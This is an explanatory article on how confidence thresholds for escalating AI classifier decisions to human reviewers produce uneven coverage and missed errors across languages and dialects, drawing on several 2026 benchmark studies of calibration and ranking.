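# How AI escalation to human reviewers breaks down unevenly across languages and dialects

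## How does an AI system decide to pass a case to a person?

Escalation, also called deferral, is when an automated system passes a case to a person. Organisations use it where software makes more decisions than people could check individually, such as in moderating posts, sorting support tickets or classifying documents. Typically, the software gives each answer a confidence score, acts alone when the score is high, and sends the remaining cases to staff. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) notes in its training material that many language tools work best on English text. People who write in other languages, in dialect or in a mixture of languages rely on the same escalation process.

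Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, gave short voice-assistant requests to gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, and had it pick the user's intent from a list of 59. A request went through automatically if the model gave its top option a probability of at least 0.9, the confidence threshold. For "hey siri what's the time", the model picked the time query at 0.98, so the request went through. It picked the same option at 0.52 for the Swahili version and 0.30 for the Javanese version, so both would go to a person even though the model's answers were correct.

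The software around the model makes most of this decision. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast classification model, distinguishes deferral, which the calling software imposes after the model has answered, from an "I don't know" option that a model learns to choose in training. An application can use both. Some systems replace a fixed cut-off with a rule learned from data, which also accounts for how good the human reviewer is. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *how enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. Small developers can now buy such a system ready-made. In October 2026, OpenAI gave all developers access to a product that classifies inputs and routes requests (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Snowflake, a database company,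 offers routing by confidence to automatic action, human review or a fallback (*Cortex AI Functions*).

The classical way to set the threshold goes back to Chow (1970), whom *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits with the first optimal rules for balancing errors against rejected cases. In its simplest form, the rule compares two losses. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from acting on it is (1 − p) times the loss from a mistake, while the loss from a review is fixed. Acting is better when p is above 1 minus the review loss divided by the mistake loss. A threshold of 0.9 therefore treats a mistake as ten times as bad as a review, provided that the reviewer gets the case right and that 0.9 really means 90%. In practice, operators also consider how many cases their staff can take. TSPA gives the example of a moderation system that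 removes posts scoring above 0.99 for hate speech and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for review. A hateful post that the model scores at 0.5 is neither removed nor reviewed.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a person, and selective error is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective error too. A missed escalation is a wrong answer that the system acts on without a person seeing it, so it adds to selective error. Coverage falls when the system makes a needless escalation, sending a right answer to a person anyway, as with the Swahili request above.

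### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model produces text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The most direct measure of its confidence is therefore the probability of the answer itself. In a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of the chosen option. For longer answers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower confidence. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give about 0.74. Developers also have to check which number a product returns. In an example from Snowflake, a model that classifies a document as an invoice returns a "probability" of 0.996 and a "confidence" of 0.976, because the second figure reflects the spread over all the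 options. With a threshold of 0.98, a system would accept the classification if it used the probability but escalate it if it used the confidence.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. The model then gives a number with its answer, or a second model scores the hedges in the reply ("probably", "might"). This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the stated confidence depends on how the question is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. At a threshold of 0.8, between 4% and 9% of the decisions changed.

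The remaining common source is agreement among samples. The system puts the same question to the model several times and counts how often the answers match. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, drew ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most frequent one. This takes ten times the computing and can still miss errors. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all the samples agreed on four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, so no threshold on agreement would have sent those to a person.

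*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, sorts 27 methods into these same families, and it is not settled which family works best. On 100 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than agreement did. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a slight edge for agreement on one measure and for stated confidence on another, but it used only 50 hard science questions, and the margins of error are too wide to separate the two. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a reason for the disagreement: the way a comparison is set up can change which source looks better, even when the answers are the same. A result about "model confidence" in some language therefore covers only one way of measuring it.

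### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of answers given at 0.8 are right. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev, a commercial decision model, sort bank customers' messages into 77 intents. Answers at 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. An operator who trusted these scores and set the threshold at 0.6 would have acted on the answers in that band, most of which were wrong.

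The standard summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 65% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) also notes that no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without further assumptions. Small differences in ECE between two languages, each measured on a few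 hundred examples, therefore deserve little weight.

Calibration is also not enough for choosing which cases to escalate. Grimbly gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold sends either every case to a person or none. Its confidence doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure this ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1, and this model scores 0.5, the same as chance.

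A model can also rank its right answers above its wrong ones perfectly and still fail to pass its errors to a person. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.95 to all its wrong ones. Passing on every answer below 0.97 would catch all the errors, but a threshold of 0.9 would catch none.

These are invented extremes, but Tao and colleagues measured both properties in 80 language models and found the correlation between them generally low, in some cases close to zero. The usual fix for bad calibration rescales all confidence numbers by one formula that keeps their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested such a fix on image classifiers and found that it improved ECE but not the choice of which cases to keep. Rescaling can change how many cases clear a fixed threshold of 0.9, but it cannot lower the error rate at a given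 coverage, because the same wrong answers still rank above the same right ones.

### The same threshold in two languages

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests in English and 1,000 in another language, B, and applies the same threshold to both. The figures are invented.

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 750 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 250 |
| Handled without a person | 800 | 500 |
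| Wrong among those handled (missed escalations) | 24 | 50 |
| Right but sent to a person (needless escalations) | 124 | 300 |
| Wrong and sent to a person | 76 | 200 |

Coverage is 80% in English and 50% in B, and selective error is 3% in English and 10% in B. B has about twice as many missed escalations and more than twice as many needless ones. But 76% of the errors in English and 80% of those in B reached a person, so an auditor who measured that share might conclude that the hand-off works slightly better in B. A reviewer would notice nothing odd either, because the AI's answer was already right in 62% of the escalated English cases and 60% of the escalated B cases.

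These figures are all correct, but the rates per request are the better guide to whether speakers get equal service. Someone sending a request in B faces a 5% chance of an unseen error and a 30% chance of a needless wait, compared with 2.4% and 12.4% in English. The share of errors caught describes the filter, and B's 80% is high in large part because so many of its requests are escalated. Escalating half of B's requests at random would already catch about half of its errors.

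Some of the difference is as it should be. A system that makes more errors in B ought to escalate more there, and as Yao and colleagues point out, lower confidence can be exactly what calibration requires in a language that the model answers less accurately. A perfect gate, sending every error to a person and nothing else, would escalate 250 requests in B and 100 in English. The actual gate sends 300 more in B than in English, of which 124 are errors and 176 are right answers. Unequal coverage alone, then, does not prove that the hand-off is broken. (Real gaps between languages turn out to survive adjustments for accuracy.)

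The needless escalations follow from three figures that any operator with labelled examples can compute. Every right answer is either handled or escalated, and the handled ones make up coverage × (1 − selective error) of all requests. Hence the identity that Yao and colleagues use:

share right but escalated = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For English this gives 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.124, and for B 0.75 − 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.30. Missed escalations are coverage × selective error, or 0.024 for English and 0.05 for B. If accuracy stays the same and selective error is low, nearly all the lost coverage consists of correct answers waiting for a person. Coverage can also be similar across languages while selective error is high. Yao and colleagues also tested a small open model that handled 71–83% of requests in every language of one benchmark, with a selective error of up to 34%.

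### Which speakers, and what each failure costs them

"Low-resource language" here means a language with little text or labelled data for training models, but definitions vary. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), a survey, describes a grouping of 2,485 languages into six classes by the amount of publicly available data, while *ABAQUS* (2026) replaces classes with a continuous index over six kinds of resource. A language can have many speakers and still be called low-resource. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists research that applied the label to Bengali, with 228 million speakers, and even to Chinese. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) finds that definitions also draw on money, history, trained people, and whether a community has a say in what developers build for it. The shortage of labelled data affects escalation because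 the model learns less about the language and the operator has fewer examples for checking whether a confidence score of 0.9 means the same as it does in English.

Dialect, non-native phrasing and code-switching can cause problems even in languages with plenty of data. A dialect has its own regular grammar and vocabulary. In African American English, for example, "the app be crashing" means that it crashes habitually. Non-native phrasing carries over patterns from a writer's first language ("I have this problem since two days") and varies from one writer to the next. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one message or conversation, as when a bank customer reports a blocked PIN by writing "mere card ka PIN block ho gaya", which mixes Hindi and English. An operator can at least detect Swahili and set a separate threshold for it. Software will probably classify the first two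 examples as English and apply the English threshold, and the third doesn't belong to any single language.

A missed escalation harms the person who sent the request. The wrong answer takes effect without anyone at the organisation seeing it, and correction depends on that person noticing and complaining. Grimbly argues that when a system's confidence ranks answers poorly, speakers of African languages are exposed to confidently wrong answers.

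A needless escalation wastes time. Yao and colleagues write that more frequent deferral can mean longer waits, though they measured only how often deferral happens, not how long people wait. The operator pays for the extra reviews, and if few reviewers read language B, the 300 right answers in its queue also delay correction of the 200 wrong ones. The operator can't release only the right answers, because nobody knows which they are until someone has reviewed them. Lowering the threshold for B would release some of them but also let more errors through.

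## Does one confidence threshold work equally well in every language?

The two studies that have tested this most directly, both from autumn 2026, suggest that it does not. In both, a threshold that suited English worked less well for speakers of most other languages. Yao and colleagues tested three commercial products and mainly found needless escalations, in which right answers had to wait for a person. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models and mainly found missed escalations. An operator needs to know which failure to expect, because correcting the two requires moving the threshold in opposite directions.

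### Right answers wait more often outside English

The requests in the first study come from MASSIVE, a public dataset of voice-assistant commands in English and 50 other languages. Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 commands at random and sent all 51 versions of each to gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, for a total of 51,000 requests per model. The question and the 59 possible intents stayed in English, as they would if a developer had written them once for all users. The confidence threshold was 0.9.

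To allow for lower accuracy outside English, the main measure uses only commands that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language. Every escalation it counts is therefore needless. The measure is the share of these commands handled automatically in English minus the share handled automatically in the other language, averaged over the 50 languages. The team fixed the sample, models, threshold and measure in a written plan before the main run, so it could not choose a threshold afterwards to make the gap look large.

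English did better than the other language in all 150 model-language pairings. The average gap was between 8.6 and 11.7 points, but it varied widely by language. Russian trailed English by only 2 points on every model, while Javanese trailed by 37 on gpt-6-luna and Tamil by 39 on Microsoft's model.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead on commands answered correctly in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
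| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error in English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

An audit that reported only ECE, the usual calibration check, for each language would have passed gpt-6-luna. Its ECE was 4.0% in English and within 1.8 points of that in every other language, differences too small for the study to detect. Yet coverage in other languages was up to 32 points lower than in English. This can happen because if confidence falls in step with accuracy, ECE stays the same but fewer answers reach the 0.9 threshold.

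Swahili speakers were less exposed to missed escalations than English speakers because the system handled so few Swahili requests alone. On gpt-6-luna, multiplying coverage by selective error shows that about 2.1% of Swahili requests ended in a missed escalation, against 3.0% of English ones, and the other two products show the same pattern. Swahili speakers had more needless escalations, with 32% of their requests going to a person although the answer was right, compared with 22% in English. Some languages don't fit this pattern. On Perplexity's model, Albanian had a coverage of 61% and the highest selective error, so about 5.0% of Albanian requests ended in a missed escalation, against 2.8% of English ones.

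### The gap is not just a matter of accuracy or of the number 0.9

A weaker model should be more hesitant even about answers that turn out to be right, so the gap between English and Swahili could reflect the models' weaker Swahili. Yao and colleagues planned a check for this. For each language, they took the rates at which right and wrong answers cleared the threshold and recombined them as if exactly 75% of the answers were right. On gpt-6-luna, 72% of right English answers and about 14% of wrong ones cleared it, which gives 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 14%, or about 57%. For Swahili, the rates were 51% and about 6%, which gives 40%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to roughly 18. Averaged over all languages, English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points.

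Perhaps, then, 0.9 is just a harsher cut-off in some languages than in others, and each language needs its own. To test this, the team fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming at a selective error of 5%, on a random half of the commands and applied it to the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits. English coverage then exceeded the average of the other languages by 17.3 to 18.9 points:

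| Coverage when every language aims at 5% selective error | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Average of the other 50 languages | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Lowest language | 9.8% (Javanese) | 29.4% (Burmese) | 39.6% (Khmer) |

On the Microsoft and Perplexity products, English had an error of only 3.6% at a threshold of 0.9, so its threshold could go down to meet the 5% target, while Albanian's had to go up. This analysis was not planned in advance, and a threshold fitted this way does not reliably keep error within 5% for any single language, since error on new commands exceeded that level in about half of the cases. But the average error was 5.1–5.2%, close to the target, so the comparison of coverage is fair. For the same level of error, these products can automate much less outside English, and moving the threshold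 does not change that.

The team ran two smaller checks on a separate sample of 150 commands. The English wording of the question and intents might have favoured English commands, so the team first had language models translate the question and intents into each language. The gap barely changed on two products, and on gpt-6-luna it grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points. The team then varied the threshold on gpt-6-luna and found that the average difference in coverage between English and the other languages was 6 points at a threshold of 0.7 and 15 points at 0.95. An operator who raises the threshold for safety will therefore tend to make the service less equal across languages.

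Languages with more data and tools tended to trail English by less, but the pattern is inconsistent. When the team grouped the languages into five resource classes, the second-poorest class trailed English by 22 points and the poorest by 17. The second-poorest class has only three languages in this sample, so the reversal may mean little. Still, it suggests that an operator cannot infer a language's coverage from its resource class.

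### Confidence falls half as much as accuracy

Du and colleagues looked at more tasks and fewer languages. They tested 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open models from a leaderboard for decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option. The leaderboard's public tests are all in English, while the new tests cover 14 languages and 17 kinds of task, including school subjects, commonsense, choosing a software tool and spotting toxic text. To compare other languages with English, the team used 25,626 items from datasets that have the same questions in several languages.

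Accuracy was lower than in English in all 325 pairings of a model with another language. It fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8. The models were slightly overconfident in English, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points, and the gap widened in other languages.

To see how this affects escalation, the team found the lowest threshold for each model at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the other languages.

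| | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

The models escalated more in Tamil, where coverage was 80% against 86% for the same items in English, but not enough. The share of all requests that ended in an unseen error was about 4.3% in English and 8% in Tamil. Swahili's results here were nearly as bad as Tamil's, although it had fewer unseen errors than English on the commercial products.

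These figures are averages over many models and tasks, and for well-resourced languages the harm is small. In eight of the thirteen languages, at least 93% of accepted answers were right. An operator who serves German and Spanish customers could reasonably tolerate that error rate. But in Tamil and Swahili, about twice as many accepted answers are wrong as the threshold was meant to allow.

### Why do the two studies find different failures?

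The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. At a threshold of 0.9, gpt-6-luna had a selective error of 5.1% in English, almost exactly the 5% that Du and colleagues chose as their target. Their averages for other languages ranged from 6.2% to 10.0%, which overlaps with the results in the main study by Yao and colleagues, where the highest figure was 8.2%. One team describes its handled requests as rarely wrong and the other describes its thresholds as broken, so the abstracts alone make the results seem further apart than they are.

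The two studies also agree when coverage is compared at equal error. Du and colleagues refitted the threshold in each language so that 95% of accepted answers would be right again. Coverage was then 85% in English, 73% on average in the other languages and 60% in Tamil. English's 12-point lead over that average is in the same direction as its 17 to 19-point lead on the commercial products. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well outside English (an average AUROC of 0.867 against 0.889), which helps explain why a new threshold alone could not restore coverage.

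The underlying weakness is shared, but whether users experience it as waiting or as unseen errors depends heavily on the task. Yao and colleagues also gave gpt-6-luna 300 items from XNLI, a dataset in 15 languages. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold of 0.9, selective error was 11% in English and 29% in Urdu. No threshold brought it down to 5% in any language, including English.

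The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened to English and Swahili requests on both tasks:

| gpt-6-luna at a threshold of 0.9, share of all requests | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Intent sorting: wrong and handled alone | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Intent sorting: right but escalated | 22% | 32% |
| Sentence inference: wrong and handled alone | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| Sentence inference: right but escalated | 21% | 25% |

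With the same model and threshold, Swahili speakers mainly face needless escalation on one task and missed escalation on the other. A company would be badly misled if it tested its threshold on customer commands and then reused it to check whether a document supports a claim.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, found the same contrast with more models, including the three commercial ones above. They set thresholds on English items for a 5% error rate and applied them in eleven other languages. On XNLI, all six models they could assess exceeded that rate, even in German and French, where 7.8% to 12.4% of accepted answers were wrong. On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near 5% and coverage fell instead. Jev, for example, accepted 46.8% of English commands and 10.8% of Swahili ones. Because the models and the threshold-setting method were the same on both datasets, neither can explain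 the contrast.

Šuppa and Kopčan warn that their comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the translation. MASSIVE contains commands adapted to each language, whereas XNLI contains translated sentence pairs that keep their English labels. If a translation obscured how two sentences relate, the label may no longer fit, and a reasonable answer given with high confidence would count as an error.

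Du and colleagues' results by task support a more modest version of the claim. Averaged over languages, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on XNLI and confidence by 4.0. On school-subject knowledge the falls were 8.3 and 4.1, and on toxicity 6.1 and 1.3. (On toxic text that people had translated into Swahili, accuracy dropped by 37 points.) Sorting texts by topic lost almost nothing. On MASSIVE, the intent-sorting task, which this study also included, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and confidence by 3.1. Confidence therefore fell less than accuracy on intent sorting too, though the gap was less than half the size of the one on XNLI. This makes a shared threshold safer for intent sorting, but still risky.

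### A lenient threshold leaves no margin

Even intent sorting can miss escalations, depending on how the operator sets the threshold. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, also used MASSIVE, but made the task easy by giving Jev only five options per command instead of the full list. They then used English commands to choose a threshold that should keep at least 95% of accepted answers right. Jev was so accurate in English that this threshold accepted more than 99% of its answers, and 96.2% of those were right.

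A threshold that accepts nearly everything filters out few errors, so when accuracy falls in another language, the additional errors reach the user. The starting accuracy of 96.2% was only 1.2 points above the promised 95%. The promise held in the 8 of 51 language versions where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points, and failed in the other 43, where it fell by 1.2 or more. The number of failures is a poor measure of the harm, since a failure can mean an accuracy of 94.5% or something much worse. Calibration was good in every version, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.9% and 3.0%.

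Yao and colleagues saw a milder form of this on gpt-6-luna. In a small side test, they lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.74, the lowest value that met a 5% error target on 83 English commands. On new commands, English had no errors among the accepted answers, but 12 of the 51 languages exceeded 5%, and Albanian reached 11%. With only 67 test commands per language, the result for any one language is uncertain. The overall pattern is still what one would expect, because tuning the threshold to automate as much English as possible removes the margin for error that other languages need.

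This explains some of the difference between the two main studies. The open models accepted 85% of English items at their threshold, while gpt-6-luna accepted 59% of English commands at a threshold of 0.9. It doesn't explain all of the difference, because Perplexity Decider accepted 78% in English and still had a selective error below 5% in Swahili.

### How much depends on the model?

Whether a model is commercial or open does not reliably predict whether it is cautious or overconfident. Version 1.1 of Perplexity's model is one of the three products whose main failure on MASSIVE was needless escalation. On the wider set of tasks that Du and colleagues used, version 1.2 was 2.3 points more overconfident outside English than in English, a larger increase than the average open model's. These opposite results are easier to explain by the tasks than by the vendor, though the two versions may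 also differ in other ways.

How bad the problem gets depends partly on the base model. Most of the open models in the study are built on one of two general-purpose models, Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8. In Tamil, the eight built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy and their overconfidence grew by 5.3 points, while the thirteen built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points and their overconfidence grew by 1.5. One developer published a model on each base, and in Tamil the Qwen-based model lost 15.0 points of accuracy and the Gemma-based model lost 3.0. A buyer couldn't tell this from the leaderboard, where the Qwen-based model ranks higher. In German and Spanish, the choice of base made hardly any difference.

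Yao and colleagues also tested an older kind of classifier, which its developer had trained on MASSIVE examples in every language. On commands it answered correctly in both English and the other language, its coverage was only 1.8 points higher in English, a far smaller gap than in the commercial products. But the gap was small mainly because the classifier was confident about nearly everything. It handled 91% of English requests without human review, and in Khmer, which had the highest error rate, 13.9% of its accepted answers were wrong.

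By contrast, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found in *TypedBench* that a commercial decision model was systematically underconfident and sensitive to the wording of the question. At a fixed threshold, such a model escalates too many cases in any language. An operator that changes models but keeps the old threshold could therefore go from missing errors to having a long review queue, or the reverse, even if its users stay the same.

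The task is the best supported of the three explanations because its effect appears within a single model at a single threshold. The margin left by the threshold has the second-strongest support. The choice of model seems to affect the size of the loss in languages such as Tamil more than it affects the type of failure.

### From benchmarks to a real queue

All of these results come from benchmark items, and most of the non-English items are translations from English. MASSIVE has been public since 2022, so models may have seen its English commands in training more often than the translations, which would exaggerate the English lead. Du and colleagues' results may instead hide part of the gap, because a language model translated 21% of their non-English comparison items, and these proved easier than the items people translated. Yao and colleagues found an even larger gap when speakers of African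 languages wrote the requests and English was the translation, so translation from English cannot fully explain the gap.

The products also change. gpt-6-luna has no version number, and when the team resent the same requests on another day, about 6% of the decisions to accept or escalate changed. The exact figure for a given language may therefore shift, but day-to-day variation is too small to explain a lead of 20 or 30 points.

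The biggest omission is human review. Neither team sent escalated cases to a person, so "needless" and "missed" describe whether the model was right, not what happened to a user. A reviewer might correct a wrong Tamil answer, miss it, or overturn a right one. With a threshold of 0.9 for gpt-6-luna, 73% of Javanese requests would go to a person, and the outcome would depend on whether the operator employs anyone who reads Javanese.

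## Why does confidence separate right from wrong answers less well in some languages?

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil and Swahili than in English, which is part of the reason a separate threshold for each language does not restore the coverage that speakers of those languages lose. Du and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.853 in Tamil, against 0.895 for the same items in English. Research on African languages, using older and smaller models, has found far larger gaps.

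Relying on a model's confidence in a new language can go wrong in three ways, each needing a different fix. Confidence may be too high or too low across the board, which is a calibration problem that rescaling the scores fixes. The ranking may be poor, with wrong answers among the most confident ones, and they will remain there after any rescaling. The questions may also simply be harder for the model in that language. A model with limited ability in Yoruba has few questions it can answer easily and confidently, and better confidence scores would not change that.

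### Good calibration, worse ranking

*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial decision model Jev on three datasets of Indonesian sentences that native speakers had translated into several of the country's more than 700 languages. Jev sorted the sentences by sentiment in two datasets and by emotion in the third. Before opening the test data, the team registered two predictions, that calibration would be worse in the regional languages than in Indonesian and that ranking would be too.

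The first prediction failed. ECE was 3.6 points lower in the regional languages on one sentiment dataset, 2.0 points lower on the other, and not reliably different on emotions. Jev's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy. (This is not true of every language. An earlier audit, which the team cites, found three times as much calibration error in Russian as in English.)

The second prediction held on all three datasets. The team measured how well confidence ranked the answers using the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. This is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the top two, the top three and so on, so lower is better. AURC was higher in the regional languages by 0.058 and 0.039 on the two sentiment datasets and by 0.090 on the emotion dataset. The team concludes that a threshold tuned on Indonesian will remove fewer errors from regional text.

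That warning is sound, but AURC also rises when a model makes more errors, even if its ranking is no worse. If every right answer outranks every wrong one and the error rate is e, AURC is e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e). This gives 0.005 when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.050 when 30% are, a rise of 0.045 even though the ranking is perfect in both cases. Fadli and colleagues found rises of about this size, and Jev did make more errors in regional languages. Its accuracy was 37 points lower in Buginese than on the same sentences in Indonesian. Some of the effect, perhaps much of it, may therefore reflect difficulty rather than worse ranking. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it compares right and wrong answers in pairs, however many there are of each.

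In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model got 44% of the English medical questions wrong and 57% of the Arabic ones. When it answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell to 10% in English but only to 35% in Arabic. Jais, a model developed for Arabic and English, improved little in either language, with its error rate in Arabic falling from 69% to 54%. The English and Arabic questions came from different benchmarks, so here too the Arabic ones may have been harder.

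### Are the questions simply harder?

Grimbly is the most careful attempt to separate ranking from difficulty. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, professionally translated into 16 African languages. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered them, and Grimbly measured each model's confidence as the probability of the option it chose. In English, AUROC was 0.82 and accuracy was about 69%. In the African languages, AUROC was 0.60 and accuracy was about 35%.

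Grimbly randomly discarded correct English answers until English accuracy matched African accuracy, and the gap stayed the same, so lower accuracy alone does not explain it. The mix of easy and hard questions does matter. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to 100 easy questions and gets 95 right, then gives 0.5 to 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. Within each group, every answer has the same confidence, so confidence cannot help find the errors and AUROC is 0.5. Over all 200 questions, AUROC is 0.81 because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. If the same model finds all 200 questions hard in another language and gives each a confidence of 0.5, its AUROC there drops to 0.5, even though it could not pick out the errors within either group before.

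Grimbly therefore compared the African languages with a different set of English questions. Each question's difficulty was the error rate among up to 5,226 other models that had answered it in English.

| Comparison on AfriMMLU | English lead in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.216 | 0.198 to 0.233 |
| Only the hardest English questions, until accuracy matches; all African questions | −0.015 | −0.056 to 0.039 |
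| The same hard questions in both | 0.046 | 0.001 to 0.101 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | 0.191 | 0.172 to 0.209 |

The gap disappears when English is limited to its hardest questions. On the hardest tenth, English AUROC is only 0.54, lower than the AUROC for the African languages on the whole test. So the models are also not good at spotting their own errors in English when the questions are hard enough. This counts against the idea that confidence works worse in African languages whatever the question.

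To compare languages at equal difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results. This removes the advantage that English gets from its mix of easy and hard questions, as in the invented example. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how Grimbly scored difficulty and weighted the groups, so the mix does not fully explain the English lead.

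Neither comparison settles the cause. Keeping only the hardest English questions matches the error rates, but the errors may have different causes. A model can fail a hard English question because it lacks the fact, and fail an easy one in Luganda because it can't read the question. The equal-difficulty comparison doesn't match the error rates, because a question that is easy in English may not be easy in Luganda. In the four easiest groups, accuracy in the African languages was 46 to 56 points lower than in English. Across models and groups, the gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy (a correlation of 0.86) and would be about zero where accuracy was equal. But accuracy was close to equal only where both languages were near chance, and at that level confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly in any language. A decisive test would need questions that a model answers equally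 well in both languages and well above chance, and AfriMMLU has almost none for these models.

Difficulty reading the questions may explain much of the gap between languages. The gap was about half as large on elementary mathematics, where the answer options are mostly numbers, and translating the questions into English also narrowed it.

Larger models did not close the AUROC gap between English and African languages. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, so the gap widened. All of these models are at least a generation old. The models that Du and colleagues tested are far more accurate and have a much smaller AUROC gap, even in Tamil. Those results don't show that Hausa or Ewe speakers now enjoy the same improvement, because Swahili is the only African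 language that the two studies share.

### What poor ranking costs

Whatever the cause, the effect on an operator is easy to calculate. Grimbly measured what share of the questions in African languages a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its own error rate in English. The share was 7.6%, even though the standard was lenient, since the models got about 31% of the English questions wrong. Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. These figures are optimistic because Grimbly set each threshold with the correct answers already known.

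With a perfect ranking, the system would accept every right answer (about 35% of the questions) and then add wrong ones until right answers made up 69% of those accepted, as in English. It would then accept 50.8% of the questions (roughly 35 ÷ 69). Low accuracy accounts for the drop from 100% to 51%, and imperfect ranking accounts for the rest of the drop, to 7.6%. Agreement among repeated answers did even worse. On the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples per question, no threshold brought the error rate down to the English level.

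Grimbly recalibrated the models' confidence by fitting a curve for each model and language that converts raw confidence into a more realistic figure (a method called Platt scaling). On new questions, this cut expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, from 0.43 to about 0.05 in the African languages. But the share of questions that the models could answer at the English error rate stayed at 7.5%.

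Recalibrating confidence with a strictly increasing function g can't separate right from wrong answers any better, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Since c ≥ t exactly when g(c) ≥ g(t), a system that accepts every answer at or above g(t) after recalibration accepts the same answers as one that used the threshold t before. Suppose a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.95 and two right ones have 0.90 and 0.80. Recalibration might lower these to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.30 to better match how often answers at those confidence levels are right, but any threshold that accepts a right answer would still accept the wrong one too.

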